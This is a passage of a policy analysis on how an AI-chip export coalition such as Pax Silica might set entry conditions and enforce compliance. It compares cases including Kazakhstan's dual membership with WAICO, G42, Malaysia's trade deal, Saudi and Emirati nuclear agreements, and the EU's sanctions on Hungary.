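An adherent is a state that follows a regime's rules without being a member. The MTCR accepts formal declarations of adherence, and Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan have made them. An adherent promises to apply the regime's guidelines and control list, including later changes. In return it gets briefings and can attend some technical meetings, but it has no vote. American law can give recognised adherents a more valuable benefit, since its missile sanctions generally do not apply to exports their governments have authorised.

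Members benefit from adherents because each one extends the controls to another country without adding a veto. If the three adherents became members, the next candidate's chance of entry would fall from about 34% to about 31% (0.97³⁸), on the earlier assumption that each member has a 3% chance of objecting. The drop would be much larger if 30 adherents became members.

Adherence does not necessarily lead to membership, because a member can veto the admission of a government that meets every requirement of adherence. Estonia and Latvia belong to both the EU and NATO and follow the regime's rules, but they remain outside it while its members are deadlocked over admissions. India declared its adherence in 2008 and became a member eight years later, after Italy dropped its objection.

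The other weakness is that a state can promise to follow the guidelines before anyone has checked its controls, as China did. If adherents to an AI coalition received chips, inspectors would need to visit them first.

### Connecting rank to chip licences

| Arrangement | Test for moving up | Who decides | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | None for the top tier; a bilateral deal could double the cap | United States | No national cap |
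| Pax Silica | None published | Apparently the United States | More standing, and a part in the working groups |
| CoCom cooperation | Export controls comparable to members' | United States, for its own licences | The same licensing treatment as members |
| MTCR | Follow the guidelines, then meet the membership criteria | The state for adherence; every member for membership | Briefings, then a vote |

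CoCom's cooperation scheme is the best model here for an AI coalition. Washington could promise easier chip licences to any country that passed the test proposed earlier for leaving the US destination list, whether or not it had signed any Pax Silica document. Malaysia could qualify without joining an American coalition. Singapore would have to pass the same test despite being a founding member. Either country would return to ordinary licensing if inspectors later found that it had stopped enforcing its re-export law.

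This would weaken Pax Silica as a club, because outsiders could get the most valuable benefit without joining. That matters very little for stopping diversion, since a chip is just as safe in a well-run Malaysian data centre whether or not Malaysia is a member. It matters more if Washington also wants political support against China, or minerals and investment from its partners, but Washington could reserve other rewards for countries that provide these.

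Countries that passed the test would also have to follow American rules without a say in them. The coalition could let them comment on non-urgent changes and give them a year to adapt. A government that wanted a vote would still have a reason to join.

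## Whether conditions draw in hedging states or push them away

A government that wants a vote in an American coalition may also want one in a Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. It is a hedging state, meaning that it keeps working ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Coalitions are often eager to have hedging states as members because these states have minerals, cheap energy or capital not yet committed to one side.

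Analysts and officials disagree about whether entry conditions draw hedging states in or push them towards the rival.

### Why conditions might attract or repel

The argument for attraction starts with chips, because a state that wants the best ones has almost no alternative supplier. China also makes AI chips, but US export controls have limited its production. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that Chinese firms short of chips serve domestic demand first and give up markets such as India. Countries friendly with China seem to have the same difficulty. The head of Russia's Sberbank visited China in May 2026 to discuss access to its most advanced chips, but a source told Reuters that the talks produced nothing concrete (UNN, *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation in the AI sector with Russia*).

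Entry can also reassure investors. Alimzhanov's *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (2026) called the country's accession an "investment signal". A bank asked to finance a data centre in Kazakhstan has to guess whether the chips will arrive, and an American endorsement makes that guess easier. A strict entry condition would make the endorsement more convincing.

The argument that conditions push hedging states away is mostly about autonomy. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described Washington and large American companies as trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese technology. A government that gives up its Chinese suppliers has to trust that American policy will last. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked whether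 governments would want to bet on President Trump's policies "when you know that they might not have staying power".

Close U.S. partners also dislike being told what to do. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a European official said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". In the same report, Emirati official Omran Sharaf asked for trusted partners to be included in the process, so that they apply similar standards without having them "imposed". He said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that the UAE's goal is "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

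China offers technology with fewer demands. Anyone can download its open-weight models, and the research lab AidData has counted Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). This offer could shrink, because Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried. Governments would keep any weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

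Both arguments could be right about different goods, since chips have few substitutes and models have many. Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, has a deal for Nvidia's chips and in September 2026 unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. A condition about what happens to the chips would let Humain keep both. A demand to take the American side in AI generally would make it give up the Chinese model, which it can get cheaply, to keep the chips, which it can't replace.

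### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan has hedged since independence. Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, describes a "multivector" foreign policy that cultivates ties with Russia, China, the United States and Europe at once and faces no serious opposition at home. The policy has disappointed Russia and China as well as the United States. Russia and China wanted Kazakhstan to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but in 2024 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev declined to seek full membership. As a compromise, Kazakhstan became a BRICS partner in January 2025.

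Kazakhstan hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and factories to process its minerals at home, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). American chips are even more important to Kazakhstan. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s and that the first could not start until Kazakhstan received an American export licence. The American developer Firebird plans to help build a much larger complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with 100,000 GPUs and a planned investment of $10 billion. The minister in charge wants 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027.

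China's offer to Kazakhstan was partly about status. At the Shanghai conference in July, Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. Kazakhstan also hopes to influence AI standards as a founding member of WAICO. It could sign both texts because neither founder had publicly made exclusivity a condition of entry.

The State Department then considered adding a condition. On 14 August Reuters reported that officials had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, adding that signatories could not combine a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China. An anonymous American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

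The wording left room for argument. It covered the Declaration, so a government that had signed only the Opportunity Statement could perhaps join WAICO and keep its looser tie to Washington. It also covered only initiatives with conflicting expectations. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) asked what Kazakhstan had promised in WAICO and whether that would affect any Pax Silica project. WAICO's known duties are so light that a conflict would be hard to show.

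There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* described it as reportedly unsent and open to amendment. But in October the department took a similar position publicly, telling journalists that a country would not count as a trusted partner if it was also "substantively engaging" with efforts to promote a rival vision of the technology. This standard is looser than the draft's, because a state could remain a WAICO member on paper without doing anything substantive. It would also be hard for a government to know when its engagement counted as substantive.

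Kazakhstan did not respond publicly to the leaked draft, but it kept working with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that on 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research and were also working on models for managing water. In an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tokayev warned against letting AI become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and described his country's approach to WAICO as aligned with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia found no established connection between his remarks and the American draft.

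Relations with Washington do not seem to have suffered much either. *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (Kemelova, 2026) appeared a month after the leak. Nvidia's chief executive visited Astana in October, when the Kazakh company Freedom Holding announced a large order for B300 chips. Kazakhstan was still in both coalitions after the November summit in Shenzhen, according to the opinion article *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* in The Standard.

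It was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration that month, according to Tulsa Today. Its absence could be a mild penalty for joining WAICO, but no other state that joined after February signed either.

Washington has good reasons not to pressure Kazakhstan. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators received, more than any country except Canada. Pax Silica exists partly to secure supplies like these. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL (2026), the American-funded broadcaster, said that pressure could easily backfire and doubted that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on certain issues. Kazakhstan's long border with China supports his view, since the country would have to live with the consequences of a quarrel.

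### Whether the threat affected anyone else

Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO and wants more cooperation with the United States, but has not joined Pax Silica. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, answered the American position indirectly at a forum in Tashkent ten days after the leak. He praised America's advanced chips and models and China's cheaper open ones, and concluded that "we would like to have access to both". Indonesia, another WAICO member, has taken a similar view. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both coalitions and choose the best system.

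Statements like these are easy to make, and a government that was about to give in would probably make them too, so membership is better evidence. Eight states joined WAICO in the two weeks after its founding ceremony, all before the leak. In the following three months the published total rose by one at most. By late October Singapore was considering WAICO membership but had not announced a decision, and no other Pax Silica signatory had followed Kazakhstan into WAICO.

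So the threat may have discouraged new double memberships even though it didn't end the existing one. That would make sense, because leaving WAICO would mean publicly insulting Xi a few months after standing next to him, whereas Singapore can take longer to decide. But signings would probably have slowed without any American letter, because states that were keen on WAICO had every reason to sign at the start.

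In Uzbekistan's case, the position works against Washington's aims. Kazakhstan signed with the United States first and kept its place, but Uzbekistan would apparently have to give up WAICO to join now, so it could reasonably conclude that it should have signed everything in the summer.

### India after its late invitation

India was not part of the December 2025 launch of Pax Silica, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. India received an invitation early in 2026 and signed in February, on the last day of the AI summit it was hosting.

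The offer was access to American technology, and the only apparent condition was agreement with a loosely worded Declaration. These terms were much milder than those of the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, which India had resented a year earlier.

Exclusion may have made membership more attractive to India, because a government left out of a group has to explain why to voters until it joins. But India and the United States had also just concluded an interim trade deal, which improved relations generally, and the AI summit gave both governments a good occasion for a ceremony. One case is not enough to separate these influences.

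India's accession also did not end its hedging. Bhandari expects it to keep guarding against crippling dependence on American technology. If India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, he thinks it would probably do so for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. An entry condition requiring that exclusion would then look effective but change very little.

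India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it is more deeply involved than Kazakhstan. It has also stayed out of WAICO. But India has a disputed border with China, which is enough to explain its reluctance to join a Chinese-led organisation without reference to the United States.

### Fighter jets and chips in the UAE

The UAE is a better test case than most because the same ruling family rejected one set of American conditions about Chinese technology and accepted another within about two years.

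The first offer was the F-35, the most advanced fighter jet the United States exports. After the UAE established relations with Israel in 2020, the Trump administration agreed to sell it up to 50 of the jets in a package of about $23 billion that also included drones and munitions. The Biden administration continued the sale but wanted further assurances. American officials worried that Huawei equipment in Emirati networks could help China study the aircraft, and they wanted limits on how the UAE could use the jets.

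In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis. That month the UAE also ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is not a stealth aircraft, so it was an imperfect substitute, but France attached fewer restrictions to its sale.

At about the same time, the UAE did stop work on a Chinese facility at a port near Abu Dhabi after the United States objected that the facility was military, which Emirati officials denied. That concession was limited to one building project, while accepting the F-35 terms would have given American officials a say in Emirati telecoms and air operations for as long as the jets were in service, possibly 30 years or more.

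The second offer concerned chips and investment. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese firms including ByteDance. American officials made clear that these ties endangered its access to American technology. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and in February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, under an assurance agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped shape.

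The main difference is probably that no French company sold chips that could replace Nvidia's. The terms were also easier to meet, since a company can remove its servers and sell its shares, and then show that it has done so.

However, the condition applied only to G42, so the state lost much less than the company did. According to press reports in 2024, the fund that had held G42's Chinese stakes was taken over by Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm chaired by the same member of the ruling family as G42. If so, the family kept the investments and still got the American partnership. The separation had some value to Washington, which mostly wanted to keep Chinese equipment and staff away from the chips. But a hedging state can accept an exclusivity clause for one company and continue hedging through others.

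G42's experience also supports the worry that a partner has less bargaining power after it gives up its alternatives. The United States did not approve a large direct purchase of Nvidia chips by G42 until November 2025, almost two years after the company said it would drop Chinese hardware. Washington has since added demands, including that G42 become a "U.S. company" to keep its licence-free status. G42 may be happy with that bargain, but other companies considering the same choice will notice that the terms became stricter after G42 committed.

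### Malaysia's trade deal

Malaysia accepted some of the most explicit alignment terms of any hedging state. It signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, during Trump's visit to Kuala Lumpur. The United States would keep its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and remove it from more than 1,700 product lines.

In return, Malaysia agreed to open its markets further and to align with certain American restrictions on other countries. If the United States restricted imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons, it could notify Malaysia, which would then adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia also promised to cooperate on export controls for sensitive technologies. If Malaysia made a new trade agreement with a country that threatened essential American interests, the United States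 could end the deal and bring back higher tariffs.

Critics in Malaysia accused the government of surrendering the country's sovereignty. Ministers replied that the clause applied only to concerns both countries shared, so Malaysia would still decide for itself. The wording partly supports both readings, because it refers to a shared concern but lets Washington decide when to send a notification. China, Malaysia's largest trading partner, expressed "grave concerns".

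The bargain broke down within five months. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary tariff under another law, and this tariff applied to countries whether or not they had made concessions. Malaysia had promised alignment in return for better treatment than other countries, and it lost much of that advantage. News reports in March quoted its trade minister as calling the agreement null and void.

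The minister's remark suggests that Malaysia no longer felt bound by the treaty, though it doesn't settle the treaty's legal status. The Standard's article lists Malaysia as a member of WAICO, which would be a strange choice for a government that still intended to follow American economic security policy. In November Washington put Malaysia on its list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion.

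This is weak evidence that conditions attract hedging states. Malaysia was mainly trying to avoid a penalty, since the tariff it wanted reduced had not existed a year earlier. A state may sign almost anything under that kind of pressure, as Greece did with its lenders, and then drop it once the pressure eases. The case is better evidence that a state's promise of alignment lasts about as long as the benefit it received in return.

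### Nuclear cooperation with two neighbours

The United States asked two neighbouring states to accept the same condition for nuclear exports, which allows a comparison that is not yet possible with AI. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country needs a cooperation agreement before American companies can sell it reactors or nuclear fuel. The law requires nine non-proliferation commitments, such as international inspection. It does not require a country to give up enriching uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

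The UAE still agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, terms that American officials began to call the "gold standard". It also obtained a clause that let it ask to renegotiate if another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons received better terms.

The UAE bought its reactors from South Korea, but their design included American technology, so the agreement with Washington helped make the purchase possible. The last of the four reactors at Barakah began commercial operation in 2024.

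But the condition probably did not change Emirati policy. The government had already renounced enrichment in a policy paper in April 2008, before it signed the agreement with Washington. It wanted electricity, buying fuel was cheaper than making it, and a public commitment reassured suppliers who remembered that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had used Dubai as a hub. A strict condition gives a government in that position a convenient way to prove its intentions.

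Saudi Arabia refused the same condition for well over a decade. It would like to process its own uranium, and it did not want to renounce an ability that Iran had. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. That made the refusal look like more than national pride, and it gave Washington a reason to keep the condition.

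In the end the United States conceded more than Saudi Arabia did. The two governments said in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations. According to news agencies' accounts of a report to Congress in early 2026, the proposed agreement would neither prohibit Saudi enrichment nor require the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. It would rely on a separate safeguards agreement between the two countries. Arms-control experts objected that this could leave a route to enrichment on Saudi soil.

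Saudi Arabia had talked to other suppliers by then but had not bought a large power reactor from any of them, so the condition had not driven it to buy from a rival. By waiting, it got better terms than the UAE received for agreeing promptly. Defenders of the change can still argue that a looser American agreement is safer than none, because Russia or China might supply reactors with weaker controls.

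If the agreement takes effect in that form, the UAE can ask for the same treatment, so a concession to the state that held out could weaken the UAE's commitment. If the founder of an AI coalition relaxed its inspection rules for one important hedging state, the founder should expect a similar request from every member that had already accepted them.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

The table compares the seven cases. The judgements about benefits and substitutes are rough.

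| Case | Benefit | Substitutes | Exclusive? | Conduct or alignment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, draft US position | Large if chip access depends on it, otherwise modest | Few for chips, many for models | Yes | Alignment | Kept both memberships |
| India, Pax Silica | Mostly standing | Some | No | Very little of either | Joined |
| UAE, F-35 | Large | French fighters | Partly | Both | Suspended talks |
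| G42, chips | Large | Very few | Yes, for the company | Both | Accepted |
| Malaysia, trade deal | Lower tariffs | Other export markets | Partly | Mostly alignment | Signed, then disowned it |
| UAE, nuclear | Large | Other reactor suppliers | No | Conduct | Accepted |
| Saudi Arabia, nuclear | Large | Other reactor suppliers | No | Conduct | Refused and got softer terms |

A large benefit is not enough to make a hedging state accept conditions, since the UAE turned down the F-35. The scarcity of substitutes explains the two Emirati technology cases fairly well, but it cannot explain why the UAE and Saudi Arabia reacted differently to the same nuclear condition when both had the same reactor suppliers available. The two countries' own plans explain that difference better.

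The cases only partly support the idea that states accept conditions on conduct, such as data centre inspections, more readily than conditions on alignment, such as avoiding a rival's organisation. Saudi Arabia rejected a condition on conduct, while G42 accepted something close to a change of sides.

A distinction between clearly defined and open-ended conditions fits somewhat better. G42 could finish its task by removing the equipment and selling the shares. The port project in Abu Dhabi was similar. The F-35 terms, Malaysia's promise to follow future American restrictions and the demand that Kazakhstan not engage "substantively" with a rival vision are open-ended, so a government that agrees to one cannot know what it will have to do in five years. The Emirati ban on enrichment is permanent, but its content is clear and the UAE had already chosen it.

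This pattern is somewhat suspect because it was drawn from the same seven cases it is supposed to explain. Four features that can each be high or low give 16 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Three of the seven involve the UAE, which is unusually rich and well connected in Washington. The most useful cases hold something constant, such as when one government faces two offers or two governments face the same condition.

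Selective reporting can make resistance to conditions look more common than it is. Suppose 40 governments receive a conditional offer, and 30 accept quietly while 10 resist. If journalists write about three of those that accept and six of those that resist, a researcher relying on press reports would find a resistance rate of 67%, when the true rate is 25%. The record could also understate resistance, because a state that decides early that the conditions are too demanding may never apply, and its decision would go unreported. Seven famous cases are therefore enough to show that a particular response is possible, but not to estimate how common it is.

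These cases at least rule out the strongest version of each view. Conditions do not always repel hedging states, since G42 complied with an expensive one, and states that need scarce American technology can still resist American pressure, as Kazakhstan did when it kept its WAICO membership despite needing Nvidia's chips. Waiting is also more common than either view suggests. Saudi Arabia waited for better terms, Singapore has postponed a decision on WAICO, and Kazakhstan has not answered an unconfirmed American letter.

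Washington could replace its open-ended demand on Kazakhstan with one that Kazakhstan could fully meet. For chips, the main risk may come more from Russia than from WAICO. In November, a month after Freedom Holding's B300 order was announced, Tokayev told Vladimir Putin that Russian companies such as Yandex could count on "comprehensive support" in Kazakhstan. A new Russian decree also lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services approve. Under the November chip rule, a Kazakh data centre would already need American authorisation to give restricted companies access to more than about 223 B300s.

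A condition for the Ekibastuz complex could build on that rule. Kazakhstan could require its operators to disclose their large customers and those customers' owners, and let inspectors compare the records with the machines on site. Kazakhstan could accept the condition without leaving WAICO, and Washington could check whether it had complied.

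## Suspension, expulsion and lost leverage after admission

Suppose Kazakhstan accepted such a condition for the Ekibastuz complex, received its chips and then stopped letting inspectors in. The United States could refuse to send more, but it could not easily take back the chips already running. A founder usually has the most influence over a state just before admitting it. Once admitted, the state has received the largest reward and may have a vote on its own punishment.

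Unanimity also starts to work in the state's favour, because one friendly member can stop the others from suspending it.

### What a member stands to lose

A member has a reason to keep complying if

rW ≥ K

W is the value of what the coalition can still withhold, r is the chance members agree to withhold it, and K is what a member gives up by complying.

Suppose a state joins a coalition to buy 100,000 chips, and that complying is as much of a burden to it each year as going without 15,000 of them. Before delivery the founder can withhold all 100,000 and needs nobody's permission, so r is close to 1 and the state complies. Once the chips are installed, the state needs only 25,000 replacements a year. If suspension is an even bet, it can expect to lose 12,500 chips by breaking its word. That is less than 15,000, so it stops complying. (A longer suspension would deprive it of more replacements,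 but it would also avoid more years of compliance, so a yearly comparison is roughly fair.)

Assuming a 50% chance of suspension is not especially pessimistic. In a coalition with 26 members, like Pax Silica, suspension might require the agreement of all 25 members other than the accused. If each independently had a 3% chance of refusing, the probability that all would agree, r, would be 0.97²⁵, or about 0.47.

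The founder could instead deliver the chips in four yearly batches of 25,000.

| Chips delivered so far | What the coalition can still withhold | Expected loss if r = 0.5 | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 75,000 | 37,500 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
| 75,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | No |
| 100,000 | 25,000 replacements a year | 12,500 | No |

Delivering the chips in batches gives the founder two years of compliance, and a state that cheats in the third year has 75,000 chips instead of 100,000. This is an improvement, but the founder still has the same problem.

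Changing the default has a larger effect. In the table, chips keep arriving unless the members vote to stop them. If each delivery instead requires a new certificate from inspectors, a disagreement among members holds up the chips. Suppose this raises r to 0.9. The expected loss from the yearly replacements alone is then 22,500, which is enough to keep the state complying even after it has received its whole order. In this example, any r of at least 0.6 is enough.

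### What a coalition can still withhold

A member that cannot buy the next generation of chips loses more computing power than the number of chips suggests. By the US measure, one of Nvidia's B300s has about 3.4 times the computing power of one of its older H100s, so a member denied 25,000 B300s would lose the equivalent of about 85,000 H100s. The founder therefore regains some leverage as the member's installed chips age, unless a rival sells something comparable or the member is content to run older models.

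Withholding spare parts gives a coalition much less leverage. If a member had 100,000 chips installed and 5% failed each year without replacement, about 81,000 would still work after four years. Withholding software is also a weak penalty at first, because the versions a data centre already has keep working. The member would notice the loss more once it needed security fixes or wanted to run models that depend on newer versions.

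Cloud access is the easiest benefit to withdraw. If a state rents half its compute from data centres in other member countries, those countries can cut off that access within a day and use the chips themselves. A founder could therefore deliver part of the reward as rented compute and keep W high while the arrangement lasted. This is one reason hedging states want chips on their own soil.

A founder can also attach new obligations to chips it has already delivered, as Washington did with its 90-day deadline for data centres serving restricted companies. But Washington backs that deadline by threatening to restrict future exports, which works only if the member wants more chips.

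### New EU members kept complying

On this reasoning, the countries that joined the European Union in 2004 should have complied less with EU law once they were in. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, tested this with data on infringements and found that virtually all the new members complied better than virtually all the old ones in the first four years. A later paper by Börzel and Sedelmeier found that newcomers had complied better than existing members in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds, all but the southern enlargement of the 1980s.

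Börzel and Sedelmeier link the good record of the eastern members to the conditions they had to meet before entry. A plausible explanation is that candidates had to build offices that could write and apply thousands of EU rules, and those offices remained after accession. On this explanation, preparing for entry permanently lowered K in the inequality. An AI coalition could get the same effect by paying for customs laboratories and trained inspectors before admission, since a government that already has them saves little by ignoring smuggling.

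However, infringement data mostly concern fairly specific legal duties. In Hungary, one of the new members in Sedelmeier's study, Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and the independent media after he returned to power in 2010. Complying would have meant giving up some of its own power, so K was far higher than for a rule on food labelling.

### Why Article 7 failed in Hungary and Poland

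The EU cannot expel a member. Its strongest sanction, under Article 7 of its treaty, is to suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of EU values. Four-fifths of the governments can issue a formal warning, but suspension requires all of them except the accused to agree that the breach has happened.

According to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026), EU institutions have started the Article 7 procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and neither case reached sanctions. Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* reports that ministers held regular hearings on Hungary but never voted, because they lacked even the four-fifths majority.

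The Polish and Hungarian governments had each promised to protect the other, so excluding the accused government from the vote was useless because the other could still block the decision. When a new government took office in Poland in late 2023, Slovakia's prime minister said that he would protect Hungary in Poland's place. Losing its vote would have been a severe penalty for any member, but the severity did not matter when the chance of the penalty being imposed was practically zero.

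The EU closed the Polish case in 2024. Hungary's remained open in autumn 2026, even though Orbán had lost the April election. Officials expected the European Parliament's report on the Hungarian case between December and early 2027. Closing the case takes a two-thirds majority in Parliament.

### Frozen money

The EU did better with penalties that no single government could block. A regulation in force since 2021 lets governments freeze EU funds by qualified majority when weak rule of law puts the budget at risk. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary, or 55% of the commitments in three regional funding programmes, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Hungary also could not collect money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund until it met 27 "super milestones" on issues such as corruption and judicial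 independence.

| Tool | What the EU could withhold | Who had to agree | What happened to Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Its vote | Every other government | No vote, in eight years |
| Budget freeze | About €6.3 billion | A qualified majority | Frozen from 2022 to 2026 |
| Recovery fund | About €10 billion | The Commission had to confirm the milestones | No claim until September 2026 |
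| Court fines | €1 million a day | Judges | Fines from 2024 over its asylum rules |

The fines show that a high r is not enough by itself. Judges could impose them without any government's vote, but €1 million a day adds up to only about 0.2% of Hungary's GDP over a year, and Orbán's government did not give in.

Hungary also bargained with its votes on other subjects. The Commission first proposed freezing €7.5 billion, but governments reduced the figure in the same week that Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of other funds after a judicial reform. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that the Hungarian government had tied its decisions on Ukraine to its EU money, and that a summit on Ukraine began the next day. At the summit, Orbán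 left the room so the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission maintained that Hungary had earned the money, and the European Parliament later sued over its release.

The funds did not stop Hungary from using its veto again. Liboreiro (2026), in *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, describes a two-month deadlock that ended only in April 2026. If a coalition excludes an accused member from the vote on its suspension but needs its agreement for everything else, that member still has many other votes to bargain with.

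The freeze did little to change Orbán's policies, and the decisive change came from voters. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026 (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Magyar had promised to bring the EU money home, and EU pressure may well have helped the government's rivals, as in Slovakia in 1998. But he also ran against corruption and poor public services after 16 years of Orbán, so the separate effect of the freeze is impossible to measure.

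Hungary complied quickly after the election. Magyar and the Commission agreed in May on a plan to release €16.4 billion, and parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions to unlock full 10bn* (2026). The deadline probably helped, because Hungary would have lost the recovery money if it had not met the milestones by 31 August. But Magyar had promised many of these reforms anyway, so his government's K was small. The Commission also ended up assessing only 127 milestones and targets, compared with 368 in the original recovery plan.

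By late November 2026 the €16.4 billion stood as follows:

- Governments had released €4.2 billion of regional funds in October.
- The Commission had approved the payment of up to €10 billion from the recovery fund, having found that Hungary met 126 of the 127 milestones. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* reports that Hungary had two months to respond about the other one, on evaluating tax rules, and could lose a proportionate part of the money.
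- The other €2.2 billion was still blocked over academic freedom and LGBTI rights, according to Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*.

Hungary got back €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion. Regional funds expire if a country does not use them in time, and Hungary had permanently lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and another €1 billion a year later. Those losses probably explain nearly all of the difference. Withheld chips would lose value in a similar way. A member that returned after two years could buy the newest generation, but its companies would still have lost two years.

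### Poland and early release

Poland's experience is a warning about ending penalties too soon. *Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice, 2026), published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that the Commission unblocked €137 billion in 2024 on the strength of an action plan by Donald Tusk's new government and some measures its predecessor had taken. The government has still not fully carried out the plan. It lacks the majority to change the constitution, and two successive presidents have obstructed its reforms. About a third of serving judges owe their appointments to a judicial council that the EU's top court considers unlawful.

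Maurice argues that the EU gave up its leverage too early and should have released the money in phases. Phased payments would probably have been safer, but it is less clear that they would have produced the missing reforms, since the presidents who blocked those reforms had little to lose if Tusk's government went without money. Withholding a benefit works best when those who can comply also want the benefit. Poland also did not receive everything at once. ABC Color's *Bruselas entrega 10.000 millones a Hungría en único pago al país* (2026) lists a final recovery payment of €12.7 billion in November 2026.

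An AI coalition could face the same difficulty if a cooperative trade ministry promised to stop chip smuggling but a powerful general owned the smuggling company. Stopping chip deliveries might weaken the ministry and leave the general as rich as before. The coalition would do better to target the general's company and continue some deliveries to data centres that inspectors could check.

### How organisations treated Russia

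Burmester and von Borzyskowski, in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, describe how organisations responded differently to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with some going as far as suspending or expelling it. The organisations' rules explain a good deal of the variation.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, could act by a two-thirds majority. It suspended Russia's right to take part in its main bodies the day after the invasion of Ukraine began. On 15 March Russia announced that it would leave, and the next day the other governments used the expulsion procedure to end its membership at once. As a result, people in Russia lost the right to take the Russian state to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it did after 16 September 2022.

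The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, rather than expelling it. Russia could no longer take part in meetings, but it still had to follow the rules on money laundering and pay its dues. It also stayed in a regional body that assesses its members against those rules. This may be the most useful precedent for an AI coalition, because the suspended member lost privileges but kept its obligations.

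The Wassenaar Arrangement has no published expulsion procedure, and Russia kept its seat and its veto. In 2024 several other members, including the United States and Britain, got around the veto by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology without waiting for the group's list to change. This worked reasonably well for the controls but did not change Russia's membership.

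NATO has no expulsion clause either. Its treaty lets a member leave with a year's notice but has no procedure for dealing with one that breaks its commitments. In 2019, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey kept the missiles, and it also kept its seat and vote in NATO. The penalty did protect the aircraft's secrets, which was much of its purpose.

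### Congo's removal from the diamond trade

The Kimberley Process certifies that rough diamonds have not financed rebel wars, and its participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another. The Republic of Congo lost its legal market when it was removed in July 2004, because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly mine and could not show where the rest came from. The Kimberley Process readmitted it in November 2007, after the country had built new controls and reviewers had visited.

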